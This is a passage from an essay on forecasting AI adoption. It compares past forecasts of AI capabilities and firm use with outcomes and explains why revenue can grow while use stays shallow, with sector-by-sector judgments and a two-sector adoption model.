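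They have since paid more attention to the research date. In the *Guide*, they explained that they had said little about AI improving itself because they did not expect self-improvement to overcome outside bottlenecks. In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced STABL, a research organization that will measure progress towards AI that improves itself. They still expect human and organizational change to set the pace of social transformation more than AI capabilities do, but they regard bottlenecks as something to study and remove. With new medicines, for example, AI may speed up discovery while clinical trials still take years, so they ask how to make the trials faster.

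None of these forecasts includes firm size or links between firms as a separate input. Lashkari and colleagues' projection to 2035 does include firm size, but it covers only computer vision and leaves out coordination between firms.

### How past forecasts did

The Census Bureau asks firms whether they expect to use AI in six months. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, by Highfill and Samuels, compares their answers from 2023 to 2026 with what they later reported. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis summary *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* reports that the predictions were within 2 percentage points of actual use on average, with large differences between industries.

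Firms at first overestimated how quickly they would adopt AI. TechInformed reports that in the third quarter of 2023 they expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. For a short period after that, use grew faster than they expected. By late 2025 their forecasts were close, with just over 20% expecting to use AI within six months and just over 21% doing so. Firms in professional services and finance still underestimated how much their own use would grow.

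An error of 2 percentage points is small when 21% of firms use AI, but it would have been about half the adoption rate in 2023, when roughly 4% did. The forecasts also looked only six months ahead and counted only whether a firm used AI at all, so they are little help in predicting how soon AI will do most of the work.

To check whether early adopters got what they wanted, Highfill and Samuels also compared firms' reasons for using AI in 2016 to 2018 with each industry's later results. Industries whose firms wanted to expand their range of goods or services later had faster productivity growth. Industries whose firms wanted to automate labour did not show a significant relative fall in labour's contribution to output growth. Industry-wide data can easily miss changes inside a few early adopters, so this is weak evidence that the automation failed.

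Forecasts of AI's technical progress have mostly been too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including Todd's own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd says it would have worked fairly well to assume that what they promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

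| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves a famous open maths problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
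| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Effect on GDP and employment | No large effect yet (most forecasters) | No large effect yet |

The forecast errors get smaller towards the bottom of the table. Researchers' forecasts for mathematics were off by almost three decades, superforecasters' revenue forecasts were off by about half a year, and most forecasters correctly predicted that GDP and employment would hardly change. This pattern would be expected if slow deployment keeps surprises in the lab from quickly affecting the economy.

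The lack of economic surprises so far could also mean that they haven't arrived yet. Firms have had only months to use the capabilities models gained in 2026. A forecast of no large effect is also easy to get right, because most technologies have no large effect in any given year. Forecasters who underestimated AI's capabilities in 2025 may still have underestimated its economic effects in 2030.

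*AI 2027* has held up well so far. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. The scenario projected that the leading AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. These results test its account of the labs and their early customers, but not yet its assumption that the rest of the economy will follow soon afterwards.

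Kokotajlo's earlier record gives some reason to doubt that assumption. Narayanan and Kapoor praise his 2021 essay *What 2026 looks like* for its accuracy about the technology itself. But its predictions of social effects did not, overall, even get the direction right, as Kokotajlo has acknowledged.

### Why revenue can soar while use stays shallow

The two companies' combined revenue of $100 billion a year was less than a tenth of one percent of world output, which is more than $100 trillion. That is compatible with executives using AI for 1.5 hours a week.

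Suppose firms pay $10 trillion a year for work that AI can do, and AI companies charge a tenth of the wages their systems replace. If AI's share of that work rises from 1% to 5%, AI companies' annual revenue grows fivefold, from $10 billion to $50 billion, while people still do 95% of the work.

AI revenue can come from a few heavy users. A software company that runs agents all night may spend more on AI than a thousand restaurants with chatbot subscriptions. Some revenue comes from consumers, whose spending is unrelated to how firms work, and firms often pay for pilots before they change anything. A survey of 734 senior US finance executives, published by RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, found that AI investment had already spread across sectors and that firms expected it to grow rapidly in 2026, but that adoption was "broad but shallow".

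Revenue is a better guide to how much money AI companies have for research than to when AI will be widely used. Falling prices make it even harder to infer use from revenue, because AI can do far more work for the same revenue when each task costs less. To estimate when AI will be widely used, a forecaster needs the share of work that AI does in each sector.

### What to change, sector by sector

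Todd's results are a good reason to expect AI capabilities sooner. How much sooner to expect their wide use in a sector depends on what is holding that sector back.

| Kind of work | How much a better model should move the forecast | What else to watch |
|---|---|---|
| AI research and software | A lot, often within months | Finished releases, rather than lines of code |
| Finance, law, accounting and consulting | A lot for drafting and analysis, less for work that someone must sign | Whether firms let agents do the checking, and whether clients pay by the hour |
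| Standard tasks in small firms, such as booking dental appointments | Little until a vendor sells a finished product | The cost of connecting it, including the owner's time |
| Work split among many firms, such as building and freight | Little | Shared data formats, liability rules, and large buyers that require agents |
| Large firms with weak rivalry, such as major railroads | Little | New competitors, regulation and agreements with unions |

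These are rough judgments, and a sector can contain several kinds of work. A hospital could use an agent to write its notes this year but wait a decade for one that arranges a patient's care with five other organizations. Firms' own forecasts are a useful starting point for finance and professional services, but they have recently been too low.

The two-sector example shows why capability surprises can matter less than they seem to. Suppose AI becomes able to do the work two years earlier than expected. If sector B is waiting for better models, its adoption curve and the date when AI does half of all work both move two years earlier. But if sector B is waiting for a law, a standard or the expiry of old contracts, its midpoint stays in the same calendar year. The 50% date moves by less than a month, because sector A would have finished adopting by then anyway.

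These worlds are hard to tell apart early on from economy-wide figures. In year three of the example, AI does 22% of all work if sector B is slow and 25% if it reaches its midpoint in half the time and adopts at twice the speed. Surveys with different wording already disagree by more than three percentage points. Within sector B, the figures are 3% and 8%, so a forecaster would learn more from a good yearly measure of how much work agents do in construction, freight or health care than from a better national average.
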